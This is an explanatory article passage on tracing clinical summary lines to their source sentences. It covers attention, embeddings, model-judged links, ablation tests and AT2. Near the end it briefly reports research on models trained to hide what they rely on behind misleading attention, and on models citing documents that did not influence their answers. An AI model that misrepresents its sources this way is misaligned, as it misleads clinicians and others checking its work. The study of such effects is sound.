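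On text without images, the January version scored lower with older models, reaching 76.3 with Qwen2.5-VL and 62.3 with LLaVA-NeXT. The set of linked sentences was exactly right for 58.7% of the lines from Qwen2.5-VL and 23.3% of those from LLaVA-NeXT. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because Yan, Nguyen and colleagues chose the Qwen model's threshold, 0.16, on the same examples they used to report its result. The later version changed both the models and the voting rule, so the improvement cannot be attributed to either change alone.

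For the photographs, the January version could use attention to the image itself or replace the image with a one-sentence caption that the model had written. With Qwen2.5-VL, the text and image links were both exactly right in 34.9% of lines with captions and 26.5% with image attention. But a link to a caption leads to the model's own description, so if the caption calls a mole a wart, the summary and its apparent source will contain the same mistake.

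The groundedness score was much less reliable at detecting unsupported lines than attention was at finding the sources of supported ones. Its AUROC was 0.77 with a medically tuned model and 0.59 with the general one. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported line scores lower than a randomly chosen supported line, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the general model, the score would put about four in ten such pairs in the wrong order.

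Yan, Guo and colleagues found a similar result in question answering. With one model, low total attention on an audio clip detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74. The measure did not work for video or documents, or with a second model, and they concluded that attention strength is not a general detector of wrong answers. A hospital would have to validate a groundedness score on its own model and notes, and repeat the validation whenever the supplier changed the model.

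### Withholding the weakest lines

The system uses the score to withhold the lowest-scoring lines or send them to a clinician for checking. Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth raised the share of supported lines from 61.7% to 72.6%.

Of 3,000 lines, about 1,850 are supported and 1,150 are unsupported or only partly supported. The system withholds 600 lines and shows 2,400, of which about 658 (27.4%) are still faulty.

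So the system catches about 490 of the 1,150 faulty lines, roughly 43%. Choosing 600 lines at random would catch about 230, so the score is informative. The lines it flags are usually faulty, and only about 110 of the 600 withheld lines are supported. But more than a quarter of the lines it does not flag are also faulty, and a clinician who takes the absence of a warning as approval would accept them all. With an AUROC of 0.59, the gain over random selection would be much smaller.

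Deleting the flagged lines also turns about 110 supported statements into possible omissions. If one of them is "Repeat haemoglobin within 48 hours", the family doctor may never learn that a blood test is due. Showing the line with a warning would avoid this.

### What the reference labels measured

Claude Opus 4.6, rather than a clinician, produced the reference links in the ClinTrace data, and it also judged whether each line was supported. An F1 score of 97 therefore means close agreement with another language model, whose errors are unknown.

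The instructions to the judge also mixed support with influence. The judge had to identify which parts of the source a line was "derived from", but it received only the source and the finished line. Without access to the model that wrote the summary, it could only compare meanings. High agreement with such labels is evidence that the links lead to supporting text, but it provides little evidence that this text influenced the summary.

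The sources were also much shorter than a discharge note. One of the published X-ray examples has four sentences and another has five, so even a random link would often be correct. A discharge note can have over a hundred sentences, and a summary drafted from the whole hospital stay may draw on a thousand. The F1 range of 88 to 97 should not be assumed to apply to either task without a new test.

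Yan, Nguyen and colleagues compared attention with self-citation, in which the model that wrote the summary names its own sources. In the ClinTrace experiments, self-citation scored near chance. In January, its F1 scores were 40.1 and 42.6 with the two older models. But the researchers gave these small models much the same prompt as they gave the judge. The reference answers therefore came from nearly the same method as self-citation, which lost to attention, and the main difference was that the judge was a stronger model. If a strong model's answers are good enough to serve as the reference, a hospital could show those answers as its links.

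### Linking by similarity

Embedding similarity needs no access to the model that wrote the summary. A separate network turns each sentence into a vector, or embedding, trained so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The program then computes the cosine similarity of a summary line's vector u and a source sentence's vector v,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

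and links every pair above a threshold. This is fast and works with any summary, including one that a person wrote. Its weakness is that related sentences can have very different implications. "Apixaban stopped" and "Continues apixaban 5 mg twice daily" concern the same drug and the same decision, so their vectors are likely to be close.

In the January experiments, similarity had a slightly lower F1 than attention for lines from Qwen2.5-VL (72.1 against 76.3) and a slightly higher one for lines from LLaVA-NeXT (63.9 against 62.3). Attention more often found exactly the right set of sentences, with 58.7% against 41.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and 23.3% against 13.5% for LLaVA-NeXT. On long documents in which people had marked the sources, Yan, Guo and colleagues found that the top-ranked source was correct for 70% of answers with attention and 53% with similarity.

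ArchEHR-QA 2026, a competition that used excerpts from intensive-care patients' notes, is a harder clinical test. Clinicians wrote short answers to patients' questions, and experts linked each answer sentence to the note sentences that supported it. The excerpts in the larger test set averaged 26 sentences. *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Yurt, Karl and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 59.5 for a modern embedding model with 8 billion parameters. The model found 69% of the correct links, but nearly half of the links it made were wrong.

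More elaborate matching helped somewhat. *QU-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (AL-Smadi, 2026) used a cross-encoder, which processes the two sentences together instead of giving each its own vector, and scored 67.2. Such a network can in principle learn that "stopped" and "continues" conflict, but the competition supplied only 20 annotated cases for training, which AL-Smadi considers too few to learn which sentences are relevant.

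### Asking a model for the sources

In *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) gave a large language model the numbered sentences of the note and of the answer. They instructed it to return, for each answer sentence, the smallest set of note sentences that contained all the relevant information, or an empty list if nothing supported it. A majority vote of three models won the competition with an F1 of 81.5.

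| Method on ArchEHR-QA 2026 | Source | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Yurt and colleagues | 59.5 |
| Cross-encoder (100 cases only) | AL-Smadi | 67.2 |
| Asking a 35-billion-parameter model on a local computer | Yurt and colleagues | 74.8 |
| Median team | Jonker and colleagues | 77.5 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, no worked examples | Jonker and colleagues | 81.2 |
| Vote of three models | Jonker and colleagues | 81.5 |

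The single model was almost as good as the vote of three, which takes about three times as much computation. Patient data can also stay in the hospital. Yurt and colleagues ran their 35-billion-parameter model on a laptop-class machine, and Jonker and colleagues got an average F1 of 81.0 on the 20 development cases with MedGemma, a medical model that a hospital can run itself.

An F1 of about 81 still leaves many errors. Jonker and colleagues describe a case where two note sentences together supported one claim. The model found one but missed the other, which listed warning symptoms in different words. A reader of that link would see real support but not know that part of it was missing. The competition also provides little evidence about fabricated lines, because clinicians had written the answers.

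*LCDS* (2025), a system for drafting discharge notes, gives GPT-4o each generated sentence, and GPT-4o returns the identifiers of the supporting sentences in the patient's record. When the user clicks on a generated sentence, the interface highlights its supporting sentences.

Asking for the sources afterwards is safer than asking the model to cite as it writes. When Yan, Guo and colleagues added a request for citations to one model's prompt, its accuracy on video questions fell from 72.3% to 55.3%. For audio, 32 of the 120 answers that gave a time span repeated the example from the instruction. The problem was much smaller for documents, where the same model cited a valid source in 82% of its answers.

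*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) compares using a model's attention to find sources with asking the model for them, on the same long documents. Few attention heads are useful for this (about 80% of the 1,536 heads scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the method uses 90 labelled examples to select heads. ClinTrace averages over all heads, which probably dilutes the few informative ones. For text, the selected heads had an F1 of 0.60, against 0.49 for asking the same 30-billion-parameter model. Narrowing down the document first with a search step raised the attention result to 0.67. GPT-5.4 with the same search step reached 0.89.

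Attention took about 2 seconds per question, while asking the same model took nearly 16. But using attention requires access to the model's weights, which suppliers of closed models do not provide. A developer can instead run the note and the finished summary through an open model and use that model's attention, much as *MultAttnAttrib* does with finished answers. The resulting links may well lead to supporting sentences, but they do not show which sentences influenced the closed model that wrote the summary.

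## What attention weights do and do not say about a model's reasons

Even a developer with full access to the model that wrote a summary cannot assume that the sentence with the highest attention weight influenced a given line of it. Researchers have argued over this point since 2019, and two of the earliest papers used discharge notes among their test cases.

### The case against attention as explanation

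In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the assumption that the words with the most attention are responsible for a model's output. Many heat maps, including those of the coding network by Mullenbach and colleagues, depend on this assumption. Jain and Wallace argued that if it is true, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving the weights to different words should change the prediction.

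Most of their experiments used a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text in both directions and computes a vector for each word using the words before and after it. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the network predicts from that average. Two of the tasks used MIMIC-III discharge notes of about 2,000 tokens each. In one, the network predicted whether the patient had a diagnosis code for diabetes, and in the other whether the patient's anaemia was acute or chronic.

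Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which show how much the prediction changes when one word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in a note that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On the discharge notes, the average τ was between 0.38 and 0.47. A τ of 0.4 means that the two measures rank 70% of the pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

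Because τ counts every word, the arbitrary order of hundreds of irrelevant words may hide good agreement on the few that a display would highlight. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this. But the same noise affects gradients and leave-one-out scores, and on average those two still agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. Agreement between attention and gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia in a simpler network that computed each word's vector from that word alone. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from mixing information between words before applying attention.

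Jain and Wallace tested the effect of changing only the attention weights in a trained network. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and many predictions barely changed, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the prediction within 0.01 of the original. For one negative film review, the new weights shifted attention from "waste" to "was" and left the prediction essentially the same.

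The exception was notes that the network labelled as diabetic. Shuffling their attention weights changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words identify diabetes almost by themselves. Notes without diabetes contain no such words, so shuffling their weights had little effect. A summary line such as "No anticoagulant at discharge" may have the same problem, because there may be no particular sentence to highlight.

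### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the replacement weights because no trained model had produced them and the search had treated every text separately. A network that reduces hundreds of weights to one yes-or-no prediction can reach the same answer in many ways, and a second explanation does not make the first one false.

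Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the simplest, they gave every word equal weight and retrained the network. This lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on two news-sorting tasks, so they dropped those tasks, because weights that a model does not need cannot explain its predictions. The F1 score fell further on the discharge notes. In another test, they retrained the ordinary network from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights already varied a lot for notes on patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's replacement weights less surprising.

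In the third test, a simple model that processes each word in isolation receives fixed attention weights from elsewhere. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model too. The fourth trains a complete second network, the adversary, to match the original's predictions with attention that is as different as possible. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

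where TVD is the distance between the two networks' predicted probabilities ŷ, KL is the divergence between their attention weights α, and λ sets how strongly the training rewards different attention. The table gives the F1 scores on the discharge notes.

| Model | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | its own | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| LSTM | equal | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Word-by-word model | equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
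| Word-by-word model | its own | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Word-by-word model | from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Word-by-word model | from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The word-by-word model did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights clearly contain information about which words matter. For diabetes, the adversary's weights helped much less. That comparison is not entirely fair, because the adversary in this test had an F1 of only 0.690 on its own predictions, compared with 0.775 for the original LSTM. A milder adversary matched the original's F1 with clearly different attention, but Wiegreffe and Pinter do not report how much its weights helped the word-by-word model. For anaemia, the adversary's weights were as useful as the original's, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the large share of chronic cases and to a few telling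 words that are hard to avoid.

The word-by-word test shows that the weights are useful to a different model. This is better evidence that the highlighted words are important for the task than that they influenced the original prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the explanation has to be plausible to people or faithful to the model. They saw no reason to stop using attention for plausible explanations, but agreed that their adversarial models should worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation. A doctor checking a line in a clinical summary needs a plausible source, but a developer investigating an error needs to know what the model actually relied on.

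### Attention or a direct measure

For the developer, Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would start from attention at all. Input saliency methods are designed to measure how much each input word matters to a prediction. They typically cover the whole computation from the input to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. A common example multiplies the gradient by the input:

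$$s_i=\nabla_{x_i}f(x)\cdot x_i$$

Here x_i is the vector of input word i and f(x) is the model's score for its output. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to changes in that vector, and multiplying the two estimates how much the word contributed to the score. This takes one backward pass for all the words, while deleting words one by one takes a separate run for each.

Bastings and Filippova also describe weaknesses of these methods. Deleting a word can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may change because the text is odd rather than because the word mattered. Some saliency methods give unreliable results, and a separate score for each word cannot show that "stopped" and "apixaban" matter together. They limit their argument to developers who want faithful scores. They leave the question open for other users, citing a study in which attention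 trained on human markings helped people finish a task faster.

They also noted that much of the evidence in the dispute came from text classification, where attention may hardly be needed, but translation models get much worse when their attention weights are made equal. Summarisation is closer to translation, because the model has to draw on different parts of the source as it writes.

### Attention heads in a news summariser

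In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) studied 64 attention heads in a transformer that writes short summaries of news articles. Of these, 32 are in the encoder and 32 connect the decoder to the article.

Some heat maps looked easy to interpret. One decoder head seemed to pick out locations, such as Birmingham and Newcastle in an article about pests. In an earlier paper, *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) had also found heads that seemed to follow people and organisations, but the pattern was hard to see in many articles. Across 1,000 articles, the head most specialised in names gave them about 30% of its attention. Names made up 10% of the text, so the head did favour them, but most of its attention still went to other words. The clearest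 specialisation was by position. Six heads nearly always gave their largest weight to a neighbouring word.

Baan and colleagues then switched off one head at a time and compared the summaries with human-written ones using ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap. The score changed significantly only when they switched off the copy head, which had been explicitly trained to copy words from the article. They also trained the model with a penalty for keeping heads active. It shut down 34 of the 64 heads, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. The location head was among those shut down, but all the position heads stayed active. A second copy of the model, trained from a different random start, scored 38.81 and never developed a location head.

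These results show that an interpretable heat map is poor evidence that the head behind it matters to the summary. They do not prove that the location head did nothing. Another head may have carried the same information, just as a second copy of the apixaban sentence can make the first one dispensable. The model also kept training while it lost heads, so the remaining heads could take over their function. ROUGE-1 is also a coarse measure, since changing "stopped" to "continued" in a summary of about 56 tokens barely affects the score.

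Making the heat maps cleaner did not settle whether attention weights show a model's reasons. Baan and colleagues replaced softmax in most heads with sparsemax, a function that can set weights to exactly zero. The heads became more specialised, and nine of them now changed the score significantly when switched off individually. Yet the model could lose even more heads than before, with a ROUGE-1 of 38.45 after 43 of its 64 heads were removed.

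### What carries over to newer models

Most current summarisers are decoder models far larger than this one, but the warning about interpreting individual heads still applies, since most heads in the *MultAttnAttrib* experiments helped little in finding sources. However, the finding that single heads hardly matter should not be extended to groups of heads.

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) describes a small set of heads that copy information from the input into the output. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked such heads token by token. They hid a sentence in a long document and tested whether the model could retrieve it. They counted a head as active if the token it weighted most was in the hidden sentence and was also the token the model produced next.

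In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at each step, but 238 were active at some point. The set changed quickly, with only about 28% of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps active at both. When Lin and colleagues switched off the active heads at each step, the model usually failed to retrieve the sentence, while switching off as many random heads harmed retrieval much less. Other heads partly took over, but switching off 20 active heads still reduced accuracy from 100% to zero.

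This is good evidence that attention can show where a model gets its words, at least in the right heads and when the model copies exactly. It applies more directly to a drug name or a haemoglobin value than to a paraphrase. ClinTrace averages attention over all 1,024 heads. If 13 heads each gave half their attention to the right word, they would add only about 0.006 to that average, which is one reason to learn a weight for each head instead.

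Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested highlights in cases where they knew which text the model had used. In one example, a passage falsely places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Newport" without the passage but "Ankara" with it must have used the passage, so a faithful highlight should mark "Ankara". They used five models with up to 7 billion parameters and scored each highlight by the rank it gave the answer, with 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, 0.33 for third and so on.

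With two competing passages, attention from a head in the last layer scored 0.16 on average, and a gradient method scored 0.44. The best method scored 0.53. It also used attention, but from whichever head in the model did most to favour the chosen answer over its rival, so the choice of head made a large difference. This method needs a rival answer, which a summary line does not have, though a developer could try "continued" as the rival to "stopped".

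Every method did worse on long texts. Attention highlights tended to favour the earlier passage even when the answer came from the later one, while the gradient and word-removal methods tended to favour the later passage. In a discharge note, an attention highlight might therefore mark apixaban among the admission medicines and miss the later decision to stop it. The tests used short answers, so the size of this bias in summaries is unknown.

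### How information moves between words

A transformer's attention weights are hard to interpret in large part because they apply to vectors, and after the first layer the vector at each position already contains information from other words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT came from the word at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last.

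A simple calculation could recover the original word from 93% of the last layer's vectors, and that word usually remained the largest single contributor to the vector. Most of the added information came from nearby words. Much of the mixing therefore happens within a sentence, so highlighting whole sentences should be safer than highlighting single words. But Brunner and colleagues warn against adding up a position's attention over layers, because the position may hold a different mixture in each layer.

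Suppose the woman's note says "Team stopped apixaban on day 2 after GI bleed. She should not restart it before clinic." In a later layer, the vector for "it" may contain information about apixaban from the previous sentence. When the model writes "Apixaban stopped", it may give most weight to "it", and the display will colour the second sentence, which doesn't name the drug. In a decoder, information moves only from earlier words to later ones, so a misplaced highlight of this kind will fall after the real source. A doctor who finds no support in the coloured sentence should therefore read the sentences before it.

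The note can also influence a line of the summary indirectly, through an earlier line. For example, a line about stroke risk can draw on the words "apixaban stopped" earlier in the summary, and the attention weights may show little of the note's influence.

Punctuation and function words can hold information about the text before them. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors of a single token. In several families of decoder models, this worked best for punctuation and words such as "the", and worst for nouns. A large weight on a full stop may therefore reflect the text before it, though the full stop could also be an attention sink of the kind described earlier.

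The amount of information stored at a full stop varies between models. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) ran models on two prompts, one beginning "Dave is nice." and the other "Ben is purple." They replaced the vector of the first full stop with the one from the other prompt and asked "Is Ben purple?" In a DeepSeek model, the answers matched the swapped-in information about 60% of the time when the swap was at the fourth layer, and roughly 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at that layer in GPT-2, but the swap had almost no effect in Gemma. Developers therefore cannot assume that a highlight tested on one model will behave the same way on another.

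Extra attention to punctuation and short grammatical words does not necessarily change what a model does with them. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised attention to these tokens by 16–24% in small decoder models and found no consistent benefit. They confirmed the increase only over short distances, so the evidence is modest.

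Even within a single head, different weights can produce the same output. Suppose three words have one-number value vectors of 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, but a heat map would mark the outer words in the first case and the middle word in the second. Brunner and colleagues proved that such alternatives generally exist whenever a text has more tokens than a value vector has numbers. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, and any discharge note is far longer than 64 tokens. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because the model computes only one set of weights. Still, part of what a heat map displays may have no effect on the output.

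Low attention is no more conclusive than high attention. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that a model can give little attention to information it still uses.

### What a highlight can fairly claim

When the doctor clicks on "Apixaban stopped" and a sentence turns yellow, the highlight means that the chosen heads gave more weight to that sentence than to any other in the note. This makes it a sensible first place to look for support. However, the model might have written the same line without that sentence, and it may have used parts of the note that are not highlighted. "Possible source" would therefore be an accurate label for the highlight, but "Reason for this statement" would claim too much.

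## Testing whether the highlighted sentences influenced the summary

A developer who wants to label a highlight "Reason for this statement" has to show that the highlighted sentences influenced that line of the summary. Developers usually do this with an ablation test, in which they remove those sentences from the note and measure how the probability of the summary line changes.

### Removing sentences and replaying the line

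The test keeps the summary's wording fixed. If the model wrote a new summary after each removal, it might state the same fact in different words, and the tester would have to decide whether the two lines match. So the tester runs the model on the note followed by the finished summary and records the probability the model gives each token of the line. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole line, which is tiny for any line of normal length, so researchers add the probabilities' natural logarithms instead.

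The summary line "Team stopped apixaban after GI bleed; haemoglobin was 81" had two highlighted sentences in the note, one about the decision to stop apixaban and one about the haemoglobin result. Suppose the line's log-probability is −12 with the full note and −21 without those two sentences. Over ten tokens, the average falls from −1.2 to −2.1 per token, so the typical token probability falls from 0.30 to 0.12.

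A fall of 9 in log-probability makes the line about 8,100 times less likely. Removing any text may make the line less likely, so the tester also removes several random pairs of sentences, one pair at a time. If the log-probability then averages −12.4, a random removal makes the line only 1.5 times less likely. That difference would be strong evidence that at least one of the highlighted sentences influenced the line. Removing the highlighted sentences one at a time would help to show whether both did.

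Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use two measures of this kind. The top-k drop is the fall in log-probability after removing the k highest-scoring sentences:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop}=\log p(Y\mid X)-\log p(Y\mid X_{-k})$$

Y is the summary line, X is all the text before it, and X₋ₖ is the same text without those k sentences. In the example, k is 2 and the drop is 9.

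The top-k drop covers only the sentences at the top of the ranking. A heat map in many shades implies an order for all of them, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests that order. The tester removes many random sets of sentences. For each set j, the scores τ of the sentences that remain add up to a prediction of how probable the line still is. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation ρ between the measured probabilities and these predictions:

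$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{p(Y\mid X^{(j)})\big\}_j,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in X^{(j)}}\tau_i\big\}_j\Big)$$

A score of 1 means the two orders are identical, and a score of 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose the apixaban, haemoglobin and ulcer sentences have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the tester varies only these three.

| Sentences left in | Sum of scores | Log-probability of the line |
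|---|---|---|
| Ulcer, apixaban | 0.7 | −15.5 |
| Apixaban | 0.6 | −16.0 |
| Ulcer, haemoglobin | 0.4 | −18.5 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.3 | −18.0 |
| Ulcer | 0.1 | −21.0 |

The scores predict the right order except for the two rows with haemoglobin, which gives an LDS of 0.9.

The way a passage is removed can distort the result. Yan, Guo and colleagues hid a passage by replacing it with the same number of blank tokens, which keeps the other text in place. Hiding a random passage this way lowered the log-probability by 0.03 per token. Replacing the passage's vectors with their average instead lowered it by 1.70 per token, whichever passage they chose. A test using that method would mostly measure the damage from the replacement itself.

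The starting value of −12 should also come from a replay, not from probabilities saved while the model was writing. Low-precision arithmetic made the two differ in one model that Yan, Guo and colleagues tested. For documents, the most probable token in the replay matched the original at only 81% of positions.

X also includes the earlier lines of the summary, and the model may have taken the fact from one of them. A tester who suspects this can hide that line too.

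### When the note repeats a fact

Suppose the note mentions atrial fibrillation in the history, the cardiology review and the discharge diagnoses, and the summary includes "Known atrial fibrillation."

| Removed from the note | Log-probability of the line | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4.0 | – |
| History | −4.1 | 0.1 |
| Cardiology review | −4.2 | 0.2 |
| Discharge diagnoses | −4.1 | 0.1 |
| All three | −13.0 | 9.0 |

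If three sentences in a note mention the same fact, a leave-one-out test, which removes one sentence at a time, may find that none of them has much effect on the summary line stating that fact. The tester might conclude that the highlight is wrong, or even that the model did not use the note. Removing all three mentions can show that the line depends heavily on the note.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule based on relative drops. It divides each positive drop by the total and counts a sentence as a source if its share is at least 1/k, where k is now the number of sentences in the note. In a note of ten sentences, the three mentions have shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, all well above the threshold of 0.1. But this works only if removing the other seven sentences has no effect. If each of those removals also causes a drop of 0.1, the shares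 of the history and the diagnosis list fall to 0.09, and the rule attributes them to the model's existing knowledge.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in long documents such as company reports. They gave four models questions whose answers appeared in more than one place, then covered the place the benchmark lists as the source. Depending on the model, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct, but only 20–53% did when every known copy was covered. For 41–56% of the answers, covering the listed source made no difference but covering every known copy did. Each of these figures is based on only 25 to 32 answers. Copies were most common in financial reports, which restate the same figures, and least common in tutorial slides. Discharge notes are probably more like the financial reports.

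Removing random sets of sentences partly avoids the problem. If each sentence has a 50% chance of removal, all three mentions of atrial fibrillation disappear together in about one run out of eight. *ContextCite* (2024) removes sentences this way and fits a linear model to the results, with one coefficient per source. But a linear model can only add up separate effects, so it divides the score among copies. When Yuan and colleagues ran it, a source with copies received about a third of the score of a source without them, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.

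They recommend finding every copy of a fact and removing the copies together. In their automatic version, a model states the fact in one sentence, a program searches for similar passages, and the model checks whether each passage establishes the same fact. This achieved 78% of the effect of removing the copies that annotators had found. Searching only for matching words or numbers also removed the answer, but it removed three times as much of the page. In a discharge note, a search for "apixaban" would remove the admission medicines along with the decision to stop the drug. The automatic version still missed nearly half of the pages with copies, although exact duplicates are easy for a program to find.

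Removing every copy of a fact from the source text can show that a summary line depends on that fact, but not which copy the model used. This is usually enough for a display, which can highlight every place that states the fact.

### Learning which attention heads predict influence

Ablation is expensive. Leave-one-out takes a hundred extra runs of the model for a note of a hundred sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed AT2 (short for Attribution with Attention) to do most of this work once, in advance. Like ClinTrace, it computes a sentence's score from attention weights, but it gives each head its own coefficient:

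$$w_i=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{\ell h}\,\bar A_{\ell h}(i)$$

Ā is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to sentence i, averaged over the tokens of the line, and θ is the coefficient for that head. With equal coefficients, the formula is plain averaging.

Suppose a model has only two heads. The first gives 0.20 of its attention to the apixaban sentence and 0.05 to "Lives with her sister", while the second gives them 0.05 and 0.30. Plain averaging scores the sentences 0.125 and 0.175, so the sentence about the sister is highlighted. If ablations have shown that the first head is a much better guide to influence, the heads' coefficients might be 0.9 and 0.1. The scores are then 0.185 and 0.075, and the apixaban sentence is highlighted instead.

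To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and made 32 random ablations of each. They started with equal coefficients and adjusted them to maximize the correlation between the predicted and measured effects. This takes roughly 64,000 runs for each model. Scoring a new summary afterwards takes less than half the time of one run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

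The AT2 evaluation used three question-answering datasets and CNN/DailyMail, where the model summarises a news article in up to three sentences. On average across the four datasets, AT2 had larger top-5 drops and a higher LDS than plain averaging, and performed about as well as ablating each example many times. Plain averaging did especially badly with Phi-3.5-mini, one of the two models tested.

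Two of their published news summaries show how models differ. Phi-3.5-mini's summary of an article about a religious-freedom law in Indiana mentioned travel bans by other states. AT2 marked the passages about these bans, while plain averaging missed them and marked phrases such as "around the clock". In Llama-3.1-8B's summary about an arrest at a gambling firm, the two methods marked almost the same passages. Plain averaging, which ClinTrace uses, may therefore be good enough for some models, but a developer has to run ablations to find out which.

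Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so a hospital might not need to train on thousands of its own notes. However, none of the datasets was clinical.

AT2 has two weaknesses that matter for clinical notes. First, its score, like that of any linear model, only adds up separate effects, so it handles repeated facts badly. Second, attention contributes to the probability of every possible next word, including those the model does not choose. When the model is about to write "stopped", it may attend strongly to "Continues apixaban 5 mg twice daily" because "continued" is the main alternative. AT2 could give that sentence a high score even though removing it would make "stopped" more likely.

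### Ablation tests on documents

Yan, Guo and colleagues ran ablation tests on OmniTrace, which averages attention over all heads in the last third of the layers. For the document test, three models each answered 400 questions using 15 text passages and images per question. The table shows results for two of them. Each number is the fall in log-probability per token after hiding the two highest-ranked sources, minus the fall after hiding two random ones.

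| How the sources were ranked | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.216 | 0.248 |
| Attention, equal weights | 0.351 | 0.105 |
| Attention, learned weights | 0.374 | 0.432 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.368 | 0.451 |
| ContextCite | 0.389 | 0.453 |

Without extra runs, plain attention reached 95% of the leave-one-out effect with Qwen2.5-Omni but only 23% with MiniCPM-o, where it did worse than embedding similarity. Yan, Guo and colleagues had chosen the layers using Qwen2.5-Omni, and the useful heads in MiniCPM-o were mostly in other layers. Learning the weights from ablations, as AT2 does, largely fixed this.

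In a variant similar to ClinTrace's rule, each answer token counts as one vote for the source it attends to most. On documents, this variant performed as well as the standard version with Qwen2.5-Omni but worse with MiniCPM-o.

Two of their other checks would be useful for clinical summaries. One hides everything except the selected sources to see how well those sources alone preserve the answer. The other compares the sources' effect on the highlighted line with their effect on the rest of the answer. This second check matters because a sentence like "Admitted with bleeding gastric ulcer" might influence every line of a discharge summary, and highlighting it each time would not help anyone check a particular line.

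No one appears to have published an ablation test of highlights on clinical summaries, and the labels that Yan, Nguyen and colleagues used for ClinTrace do not measure whether a sentence influenced the summary. A hospital that runs an open model could do an ablation test itself on a sample of notes.

The document tests also show that the evidence a person would choose is often not what the model relied on most. Leave-one-out found more influential sources than plain attention with Qwen2.5-Omni, but its ranking agreed less well with the evidence people had marked (an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.83). Hiding the human-marked sources changed the answer less than hiding the two sources that attention ranked highest.

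### Citations attached after the answer

When a model writes its own citations, it can cite a document that supports a statement but had no influence on it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied systems that search for documents and pass them to a model along with a question. They call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it. A model may instead produce an answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalisation.

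Researchers tested this by adding words from an answer to an unrelated document. For the woman's note, the model might write "Team stopped apixaban" and cite the entry from day 2. The tester then adds "stopped apixaban" to the end of a physiotherapist's entry about walking and runs the model again. The day 2 entry is still there, so the citation should still point to it if it reflects the real source.

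Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to cite sources. The model cited the planted document in 12% of cases when that document was random, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The often-quoted 57% is therefore the success rate of planting in its most effective condition, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

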